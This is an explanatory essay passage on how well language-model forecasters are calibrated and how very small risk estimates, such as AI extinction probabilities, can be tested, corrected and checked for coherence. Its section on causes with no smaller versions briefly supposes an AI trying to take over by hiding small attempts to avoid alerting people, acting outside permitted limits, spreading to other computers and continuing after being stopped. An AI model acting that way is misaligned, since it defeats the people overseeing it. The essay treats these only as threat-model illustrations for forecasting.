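*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) presents KalshiBench, the best-known test of calibration itself. It uses 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed in October or November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the five models tested. The models had no web access. Nel reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.284 and 0.298 for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. He concludes that all five are overconfident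 and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

The prompt makes the figures for four of the models doubtful. It required a "yes" or "no" and then the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It had apparently stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a "no" with 90% confidence was recorded as a 90% chance of the event.

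If GPT-5.2's numbers are read that way, its average confidence was 80% and 65% of its answers were right, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. That is still poor, but much better than 0.395 suggests. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show smaller versions of the same mismatch. Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%, so its result is the most trustworthy. Merging Nel's ten groups into five gives this calibration curve for Claude:

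| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average stated | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude's probabilities were too extreme. Events it considered unlikely happened more often than it predicted, and events it considered likely happened less often. Its calibration error is 0.103 with these five groups and 0.120 with ten, so figures from studies that group forecasts differently are not directly comparable. Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 300 forecasts would have an average error of about 0.06 with ten groups. Claude's error is about twice that, so it is miscalibrated, but less than the raw figure suggests.

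Later results are similar. Li and colleagues split Claude Opus's Brier score on the later Polymarket questions into its parts and found a miscalibration term of 0.012, with an interval of 0.007 to 0.021. Its square root is 0.11, so the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 11 percentage points. The term doesn't show the direction of the error.

Training on resolved questions can reduce calibration error. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions and tested on 265 others. Its calibration error was lower than that of every frontier model in the comparison. Across variants of the experiment, training reduced the error from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither price nor search. The second pair of figures is a better measure of the model's own judgement.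 With 265 test questions, 0.065 may be close to the lowest error the test can measure.

### Recalibration

If a model's errors follow a pattern, a formula can correct them without changing the model. The standard formula is a logistic correction, also called Platt scaling.

1. Convert each past forecast p to log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)). A forecast of 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 2.20.
2. Find the numbers a and b for which the corrected log-odds, a + bL, would have earned the best log score on the past outcomes.
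3. Correct new forecasts with the same a and b, and convert the result back with 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bL)).
4. Check the correction on questions that resolved later than those used to fit it.

A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which suits an overconfident forecaster, while a value above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down together. The correction keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

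Fitting this formula to the ten group averages for Claude Opus 4.5 gives roughly a = −0.28 and b = 0.48. For a forecast of 90%, the corrected log-odds are −0.28 + 0.48 × 2.20, or about 0.77, which corresponds to 68%. This is close to the observed rate in the table above, where forecasts that averaged 91% came true 69% of the time.

The logistic correction changes every forecast of 90% to the same value, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues trained a small second model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, that takes both the question and the first model's forecast as input and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. In the simplest version, two numbers, α and β, define the distribution, and its mean is α / (α + β).

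The calibrator can't learn how wide its distribution should be from outcomes alone. A beta distribution with α = 30 and β = 20 has the same 60% mean as one with α = 3 and β = 2, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Since the log score for a single outcome depends only on the mean, both get the same score. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket.

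The correction was fitted to 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from older corrections. It also improved forecasts on questions from Kalshi, a platform that was not in its training data, which is good evidence that a correction can work on similar questions from another source.

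### Outside the range of the data

Applying such a correction to an extinction estimate can raise it greatly on little relevant evidence. With the values fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, the correction raises AIRO's probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity from 0.47% to 5.5% for the period to 2030, and from 0.01% to 0.9% for the next twelve months. The only grounds for such large increases would be an older model's mistakes on 300 questions, mostly about sports, politics, entertainment and companies.

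The formula assumes that the relation between stated and corrected log-odds is a straight line. Claude gave only 36 forecasts below 10%, and these averaged 5%, so the data can't show whether the line stays straight below that. Small errors in b also change the corrected odds by a much larger factor there. The 95% interval for b runs from about 0.31 to 0.66. Across that range, with a held fixed, a forecast of 90% becomes something between 60% and 76%, while a forecast of 0.47% becomes something between 2% and 13%.

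An estimate of 10%, like the median in Kauk's survey, is within the numerical range, and the formula would raise it to 21%. But the question's topic and deadline also have to match those of the questions used to fit the formula. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted logistic corrections to prices from 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that b varied with the topic and the time left. Prices on political questions were too close to 50% and had to be moved away from it, the opposite of the correction Claude needed. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that b changed sharply in sports markets as contracts neared their end. Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in b was noise, but the rest is enough to make a correction from questions that close within weeks unreliable for a question about 2100. Both studies concern market prices, and models'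 errors may vary in other ways.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator would also return an answer to an extinction question, but its training data includes no such question that resolved "yes" and never will. Its answer would depend heavily on how people forecast similar-looking questions. Metaculus supplies those forecasts in steps of one percentage point, so this part of the training can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.9%.

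Some forecasting bots also adjust their forecasts in a way users may not notice. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and then cap it at a minimum and maximum. A cap is sensible in a competition, where one confident mistake can lose more points than many small gains add. But a bot with a floor of 2% will answer at least 2% to any question about extinction, even if its models estimate less. Anyone who uses such a bot for these questions should ask for the unadjusted forecast.

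## Why very small probabilities are hard to check

A forecasting bot that never answers below 2% can still win a tournament, because the usual scores hardly penalise it for giving a 2% chance to events that happen one time in a thousand. These scores work well for elections and prices, but they are much less able to distinguish accurate estimates from inaccurate ones at very low probabilities, where many estimates of extinction risk lie.

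### The cost of a tenfold error

Suppose a type of event happens 0.1% of the time and a model says 1%. Write q for the true rate and p for the stated probability. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². No forecaster can avoid the first term. The second is the penalty for the error:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

If a model says 1% when the true chance is 0.1%, the error adds about 0.00008 to its expected Brier score on that question. Li and colleagues found a gap about 110 times as large, 0.009, between two versions of Claude Opus. If only one question in ten concerns events this rare, the error adds 0.000008 to the average score. A smaller true chance makes little difference. When the estimate p is higher than the true chance q, the error adds (p − q)², which is always below p², so an estimate of 1% adds no more than 0.0001 even if the true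 chance is one in a million.

For the log score, the expected penalty for the error is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With a true rate of 0.1% and a forecast of 1%, the two terms are −0.0023 and 0.0090, which add up to 0.0067 nats (the unit of the log score when the logarithms are natural). With a true rate of 1% and a forecast of 0.1%, they are 0.0230 and −0.0090, which add up to 0.0141 nats.

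| True rate | Stated | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.010000 | 0.0216 |

The log score is clearly better than the Brier score for very small probabilities. It penalizes an ordinary ten-point error, such as saying 60% instead of 50%, only about three times as much as saying 1% instead of 0.1%, while the Brier score penalizes it more than 120 times as much. But the log score depends heavily on the few events that do happen. When one happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 nats and one who said 0.1% gets 6.9, so a single unexpected event can decide which forecaster scores better.

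The 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* imagines two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other raises any probability below 1% to 1%. The essay estimates that the exact forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and a trillion for the Brier score. It concludes that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". These estimates are rough, and a fuller calculation gives about 2 billion forecasts for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

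However, the essay assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough for either score. Only about 1,000 of those questions concern events that rare, so a researcher could detect the 1% floor by collecting only questions of that kind. A model could answer 1,000 questions easily, though they would be a lot of work for a panel of people.

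A model can score well on average and still forecast extremes poorly, even where data are plentiful. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that leading statistical models of British wind speeds were not calibrated for extreme winds. Changing the training objective improved those forecasts but made calibration on ordinary winds somewhat worse. A developer who trains a language model on its average score over everyday questions has no particular reason to expect its smallest probabilities to be right.

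### How many questions it takes

If n independent events each have probability r, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the conventional 95% upper bound on r, the highest value that observing no events does not rule out at that level. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/n.

| Claim about the rate | Questions needed if no event happens |
|---|---|
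| Under 5% | 60 |
| Under 1% | 300 |
| Under 0.5% | 600 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 |

A record with no events is also hard to get. If the true rate is 0.1%, a set of 600 questions will include at least one event about 45% of the time, and one event raises the number of questions needed to support "under 0.5%" from 600 to about 950. Testing AIRO's forecast of a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months would take 30,000 years, because there is only one such question a year. Repeating the forecast every week adds almost no evidence, since the periods overlap.

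These calculations assume that the questions have independent outcomes. For example, 600 questions might each ask whether a particular bank will fail this year. If no bank fails in 19 years out of 20, and a financial crisis destroys a fifth of them in the other year, the long-run failure rate is 1%. The 600 outcomes in any one year are effectively a single observation of whether a crisis occurred. Most years will have no failures, and the 3/n rule would then wrongly put the rate below 0.5%.

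Most shared causes are weaker than this. Suppose the 600 questions come in 30 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same group. Each group is then worth about 6.9 independent questions, by the earlier formula for correlated forecasters. The full set is worth about 207, which raises the upper bound from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If the correlation is 0.5, the full set is worth about 57 independent questions and the upper bound is about 5%.

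When many questions depend on one cause, such as an election, the wrong forecaster can also look best. In the bank example, a forecaster who ignores crises and always says 0.01% scores better than the calibrated forecast of 1% in 19 years out of 20. A developer who picked a model by its results in one of those 19 years would choose one that ignores crises.

### What happens to models' extreme forecasts

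Published measurements of forecasts below 5% or above 95% are scarce. The most detailed counts come from KalshiBench, where Nel groups forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points and gives no confidence intervals. The intervals below, for Claude Opus 4.5, are calculated from his counts with the standard Wilson formula.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average stated | Events that happened | 95% interval |
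|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) | 10% to 35% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 94.6% | 14 (70%) | 48% to 85% |

If the low forecasts had been well calibrated, about two of the 36 events would have happened, and the chance of seven or more would have been about 0.3%. Claude's lowest probabilities were therefore too low on these questions, by a factor of between two and six. Qwen3-235B did worse, as 26 of 73 events happened after forecasts averaging 3.9%, but its figures are less reliable than Claude's because the prompt was confusing.

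*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a contrasting result. On 1,367 events, OpenAI's o3 often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and was almost always right when it did. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so both results may be correct. But being almost always right is a weak test of small probabilities. If a model assigns a 1% probability to events that happen 4% of the time, it will be right about 96% of the time, but its estimate will be a quarter of the true rate.

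A model's errors at one end of the probability scale may differ from its errors at the other. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was almost perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but events it rated as more likely than that happened far less often than it predicted. Changing the prompt could also reverse the direction of the error. When asked for predictions as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% probability to events that happened about 80% of the time.

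Individual surprises get more attention than tables of results. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. The essay counts this among many failures to anticipate AI progress. When an event happens, it favours a 50% forecast over a 5% forecast by ten to one, whereas a non-event would have favoured the 5% forecast by less than two to one. A few surprises can therefore be strong evidence, but only if somebody also counts the 5% forecasts for events that didn't happen.

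Measuring a rate to within a factor of two takes about eight events, which requires 160 questions if the rate is 5%, 800 if it is 1%, and 8,000 if it is 0.1%. KalshiBench has 300 questions, most of which received forecasts well above 5%.

### Floors and zeros

Some models avoid extreme values and never give a probability below 1% or 5%, while others round small probabilities down to zero. Both faults can look like caution, but the first raises an extinction estimate and the second lowers it.

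The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so the 2024 essay argues that a forecaster who is unsure of her estimate should choose the higher end of her range. This goes slightly too far because, as a footnote to the essay acknowledges, the score rewards reporting the mean. Still, the mean of a wide range is usually close to the top. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the mean is 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but about fifty times the lower one.

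A better reason to avoid very low estimates is that the risk assessment itself may be wrong. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that the chance of such a mistake often dominates when probabilities are low and the stakes are high. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.01%, a hundred times what the argument implies. Unlike a habit of answering 1%, a floor based on this reasoning would vary with the quality of the argument.

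It is easier to forbid a model from rounding to zero than to get it to choose the right small probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose instructions prohibit probabilities of 0 or 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain. A model could obey this rule by replacing every zero with 1%. The instructions also call for fine distinctions, but their example, 0.6 versus 0.7, doesn't help a model choose between 0.01 and 0.001.

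Averaging can conceal both problems. Five answers of 0% and five of 2% have a mean of 1%, which may look like a considered estimate. A single model can also understate the probability of ordinary unlikely events, as Claude did on KalshiBench, and overstate the probability of one-in-a-million events because it never goes below 1%. Raising all its low forecasts would correct its estimates for the ordinary events but worsen those for the one-in-a-million events.

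A simple check of a model's small probabilities uses events that become rarer in known steps. Worldwide, earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 are about ten times rarer than those of at least magnitude 6, and those of at least magnitude 8 are about ten times rarer again. A researcher can ask the model how likely an earthquake of at least each magnitude is in one region and one month. If the model's answers fall at first and then stop at 1%, the model has a floor, and if they drop suddenly to 0%, the model is rounding.

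### Pooling and relative risks

One remedy is to pool many rare-event questions on unrelated subjects and compare the number of events with the sum of the stated probabilities. If a model's probabilities for 2,000 independent questions average 1%, it has predicted 20 events. If four happen, it has overstated the rate about fivefold, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Models are well suited to this test because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, they can forecast many outcomes without tiring. However, the result is only an average, and it would be the same if half of the questions deserved 0.4% and the rest almost nothing.

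Scoring rules can also give more weight to very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. It covers the chance that a language model will produce some rare output, which is easier to study than rare events in the world because researchers can run the model again. A similar rule could score forecasts of rare world events, but it would not make up for the lack of observed events.

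Another remedy is to ask for relative risks, meaning how many times more likely an event becomes under some condition. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. The fivefold increase could be about right even if both percentages were ten times too high.

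Relative risks are also easier to test on smaller events. A thousand questions with a rate of 0.3% and a thousand with a rate of 1.5% should produce about 3 and 15 events, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A government could use the ratio to decide which precaution to take first, but it would need an absolute estimate to decide how much to spend. Over 75 years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 20%, and one of 0.03% to about 2%.

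### From smaller disasters to larger ones

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that the smaller losses AIRO covers could provide evidence about larger ones. How strong that evidence is depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger.

Deaths from many kinds of disaster have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events are small but a few are enormous. The simplest version is a power law:

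P(deaths ≥ x) = P(deaths ≥ 1,000) × (1,000 / x)^α

The exponent α sets how fast the probability falls. If α is 1, events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. Suppose the record of some hazard supports a 10% annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The chance of one that kills 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, then depends almost entirely on the assumed exponent:

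| Assumed α | Share of 1,000-death events that reach 800 million | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 590 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 890 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 136,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 720 million | 1 in 7 billion |

Raising the power law's exponent, α, from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the extrapolated chance of 800 million deaths fifteenfold. Good data on past disasters narrow the range for α, but slowly. The standard estimate of α is n / Σ ln(xᵢ / 1,000), where n is the number of disasters and xᵢ the deaths in each, and its standard error is about α/√n. With 25 disasters and an estimate of 0.6, the 95% interval for α is 0.36 to 0.84, and the extrapolated chance varies by a factor of about 600 across that interval. With 100 disasters, the factor is still about 25. Both factors assume that the power law holds at sizes no one has observed.

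Researchers who study rare AI failures have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts lead a model to severe behaviour. Its estimates agreed closely with direct counts where both were available, but the paper claims no accuracy for anything rarer. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to forecast an AI agent's worst failures from a small set of tasks. It also fine-tunes the agent to make these forecasts more accurate, but nobody can alter the world's disasters to make them easier to forecast.

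Forecasts can also imply an exponent. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% to a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and 3% to extinction. Extinction involves about ten times as many deaths and was given a quarter of the probability, which corresponds to an α of 0.60. The superforecasters' medians, 2.13% and 0.38%, imply 0.75. If the same power laws held for smaller events, the experts' figures would imply about 400 AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths between 2022 and 2100, and the superforecasters' more than 500, an average of five to seven a year. The first few years have had far fewer, though the disasters could come later. It seems more likely that the forecasters did not have a single power law in mind, and thought AI could cause a huge catastrophe without many smaller ones.

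### Causes with no smaller versions

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of the same essay, objects to this whole approach. It argues that accidents with mass deaths provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which it considers the main uncertainties. An AI system trying to take over might also avoid small, visible attempts because they would alert people. There might then be no minor takeovers to count, and extrapolating from accidents would give too low a figure.

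Extrapolation can also give a figure that is too high. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises the idea that a past event implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. Large systems may behave differently from small ones. For example, a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars may lead companies to fix the weakness it exploited, and a virus that kills quickly may run out of people to infect.

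Small and large disasters can share their early steps even if they end very differently. For a loss of control to kill people, an AI system probably has to act outside its permitted limits, gain access to other computers, and continue after someone tries to stop it. Each of these could happen without any deaths. Harford mentions the AI-powered hack of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that is evidence about the early steps, but it doesn't show how likely the remaining steps are, so it can't support a precise probability of extinction.

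A practical response is to ask a model to split its estimate between catastrophes that would grow out of smaller accidents and catastrophes that would happen without them. Suppose it answers 2% and 4% for the period to 2050. Ten years without an AI accident that killed 1,000 people would be a good reason to lower the 2%, but a much weaker reason to lower the 4%.

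## Checking estimates against each other

Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 that grows out of smaller accidents, and 4% to one that does not. Its estimate for any AI catastrophe by 2050 should then be about 6%. If that estimate is 12%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and we can tell this before 2050. Coherence checks like this one can show that a set of estimates contains an error, but they usually can't identify which estimate is wrong.

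### The rules

In the table, P(B given A) means the probability of B if A happens.

| Test | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Extinction by 2100 5%, survival 90% |
| Severity | P(extinction) ≤ P(death of 10% of humanity) | Extinction 3%, death of 10% of humanity 2% |
| Deadline | P(by 2050) ≤ P(by 2100) | By 2050 6%, by 2100 5% |
| Causes | Largest cause ≤ total ≤ sum of all causes | AI 4%, pandemics 3%, everything else 1%, total 12% |
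| Conjunction | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Superhuman AI 50%, catastrophe given superhuman AI 10%, both 1% |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | "Falls below 5,000" 4%, "fewer than 5,000 remain" 9% |

The probabilities of the individual causes add up to exactly the total probability only if no two causes can both occur. If the causes are independent, probabilities of 4%, 3% and 1% give a total of 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 7.8%.

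Each answer should come from a new conversation. If a model's 5% estimate for extinction is already in the conversation, the model can simply subtract it from 100 to get a matching figure for survival. Some commercial forecasters deliberately produce related estimates together to make them consistent. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's system does this with both branches of a conditional question. This is convenient for customers, but it hides the disagreements that a check is meant to find.

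Random variation can also look like incoherence. Single answers in Kauk's survey typically varied by about 4 percentage points between runs, so getting 10% for one wording and 14% for another doesn't show that a model is incoherent. Comparing the medians of ten runs for each wording mostly solves this problem.

Researchers should also check each model separately, because combined figures can be inconsistent even when each model's own figures are consistent. Suppose three models estimate the risk from AI, the risk from all other causes and the total risk as 1%, 5% and 6%; 5%, 1% and 6%; and 2%, 2% and 4%. In each set, the first two figures add up to the third, but the medians are 2%, 2% and 6%. Taking medians doesn't cause this problem for the severity and deadline rules. For example, if every model's figure for 2050 is below its figure for 2100, the median for 2050 will also be below the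 median for 2100.

### Measuring a violation

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market and measures their incoherence by the profit a trader could make from it. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p receives ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The violation score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Coherent probabilities allow no guaranteed profit, so they score zero.

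Suppose a model says 1% for extinction and 95% for survival. The trader moves the prices to 2.25% and 97.75%. If humanity dies out, the trader gains 0.8126 on the extinction price and loses 0.7968 on the survival price. If humanity survives, the trader loses 0.0127 and gains 0.0285. The profit is 0.0158 either way. For an event with probability f and a negation with probability g, the general formula is

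V = −2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 60% score roughly 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 1% and 95% miss a total of 100% by four points, as do answers of 50% and 54%, but the second pair scores only 0.0016, a tenth of the first pair's score.

Even so, the threshold is too lenient for very small risks. If a model estimates a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of survival, the second answer implies an extinction risk of 1%, ten times the first. This pair of answers scores 0.0047, which passes. For existential-risk questions, it is therefore better to also report the ratio between the two extinction risks.

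### Consistency and accuracy

Coherence would be more useful if coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they are, using 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined these into groups of logically related questions, and another model call rejected groups that lacked the intended relation.

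The forecasters came from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and included versions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each of ten rules. The researchers correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
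|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is the highest of ten results on one set of questions. The severity and deadline rules are both cases of "A implies B", where the correlation was much weaker. On news questions, the forecasters that did worse on negation were slightly more accurate. General ability may also explain much of the pattern. The models' error rates on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined results for consistency. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting, and that they tested a limited selection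 of models.

These correlations also compare forecasters overall rather than individual estimates. If one model is more coherent than another, we have some reason to trust it more in general, but its 3% for extinction isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the other model's 8%. To test longer horizons, the researchers published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

Nobody appears to have repeated the correlation study with the models of 2026. The newest evidence covers how often a more recent model breaks the rules and what happens when researchers correct it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, along with related questions written by another model. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation missed a total of 100% by about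 22 points (the root-mean-square gap, which a few very large misses can dominate). The model was much more consistent on nested questions, where one event implied the next. Its probabilities for these went in the wrong direction by an average of 1.9 points.

This fits poorly with *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which reported in 2025 that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes well. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned a rule can still break it when related questions come in separate conversations. De Neufville similarly writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but sometimes misapply probability.

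Part of the inconsistency is noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each forecast, violations of the nesting rule fell by 53% and the Brier score improved by 6.6%.

### Putting dates on an undated 10%

The deadline rule can be extended if one assumes how a risk is spread over time. The median of 10% in Kauk's survey has no deadline. Suppose it means "by the end of 2100", and that the risk is the same in each of the 74 years after 2026. If the yearly risk is h, humanity's chance of getting through all of them is

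(1 − h)⁷⁴ = 0.90

This gives h = 0.14%. The risk over the first n years is 1 − 0.90^(n/74), which is 0.6% by the end of 2030 and 3.4% by the end of 2050.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2100, constant yearly risk | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 10% by 2100, spread over time as in AIRO | 0.4% | 4.8% | 10% |
| AIRO, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The dated forecasts from AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, are fairly close to the constant-risk figures. But the two projects may not actually agree, because the comparison depends on several assumptions that may be false.

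The assumption of constant risk is the easiest to test, and the forecasts from AIRO's own models don't fit it. They put the risk over the next twelve months at 0.01%, a fourteenth of the constant yearly risk. The second row of the table keeps the 10% total but divides it among the periods in the same proportions as AIRO's forecasts. That change alone raises the 2050 figure from 3.4% to 4.8%.

The deadline is also an assumption. If only half of the 10% falls before 2101, constant risk gives 1.7% by 2050, less than a third of AIRO's forecast.

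The estimates also cover different events, extinction or disempowerment in one case and the death of a tenth of humanity in the other. A single model would contradict itself if it gave 12.3% for an event by 2100 and 10% for the same event with no deadline. Here different models answered different questions, so neither agreement nor disagreement between their figures proves anything.

According to Felesteen's *بماذا أجاب الذكاء الاصطناعي حين سُئل عن احتمال إنهاء البشرية خلال عقد؟*, the British newspaper *The Independent* asked a forecasting system how likely AI is to end humanity within ten years. After 108 searches, the system answered 0.85%. Constant risk would put the ten-year figure at 1.4%, but that figure also covers disempowerment, so a lower answer for extinction alone is unsurprising.

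A proper check would be to ask one model, in separate conversations, for the probability of the same event by 2030, by 2050, by 2100 and with no deadline. The median estimate should never fall as the deadline gets later. The increases between deadlines would show how the model's estimated risk is spread over time, so researchers would not have to assume the timing.

### Breaking a risk into steps

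A forecaster can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of AI risk this way, with a documented probability for each premise.

AI forecasters reason this way too. On a question from Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its explanation cited a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". A treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses and reach the market in time, people who rarely treat colds would have to use it, and someone would have to measure the decline.

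Long chains tend to produce low numbers. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, and six at 70% give 11.8%, so raising each step by ten percentage points more than doubles the result. Few people could say with confidence whether a step such as "the developers fail to notice the problem" deserves 60% or 70%.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 6.3%. But suppose the steps share a cause, the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. If control is hard, each step has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. With even odds between hard and easy, each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all four is

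0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

That is more than three times the naive answer, because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next step more likely. The correct probabilities to multiply are about 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. *Discussion*, a later chapter of the same thesis, considers the objection that formal models of AI risk ignore such connections, and replies that one can add the shared cause to the model as a separate variable. Modellers can do this only for causes that somebody has thought of.

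Chains also omit other paths to the same outcome. A chain that ends in an AI system seizing power leaves out a pandemic that terrorists design with an AI's help, so the product of its probabilities is a lower bound on the total risk from AI. The output of FutureSearch's system included a similar caveat, that halving colds would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Such acceleration could make several of the requirements in its chain easier to meet at once.

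Splitting a risk into causes can raise the overall estimate. A model that considers ten vivid causes one at a time may give each at least 1%, and the sum may be well above its direct estimate of the total. The best procedure is probably to ask for the total in one conversation and the parts in others, with each question about a step stating that the earlier steps have happened. If the direct estimate is 10% and the chain of steps gives 1%, the chain may have left out other paths that add up to 9%, or the model may have picked up the 10% from its training text. Asking the model to list other paths, and then estimating those separately, would help distinguish between these explanations.

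The steps can also suggest questions that resolve sooner. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees", in which the answer to one question about AI changes the probability of later ones. Researchers can eventually calculate Brier scores for forecasts on the early branches, even if they can never do so for the final question.

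### Conditional forecasts

Every step after the first in such a chain is a conditional forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the models of late 2025 were weak at conditional forecasting. In November 2026, specialists told Astral Codex Ten that they thought models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The institute was working on a new benchmark and expected results within a few months.

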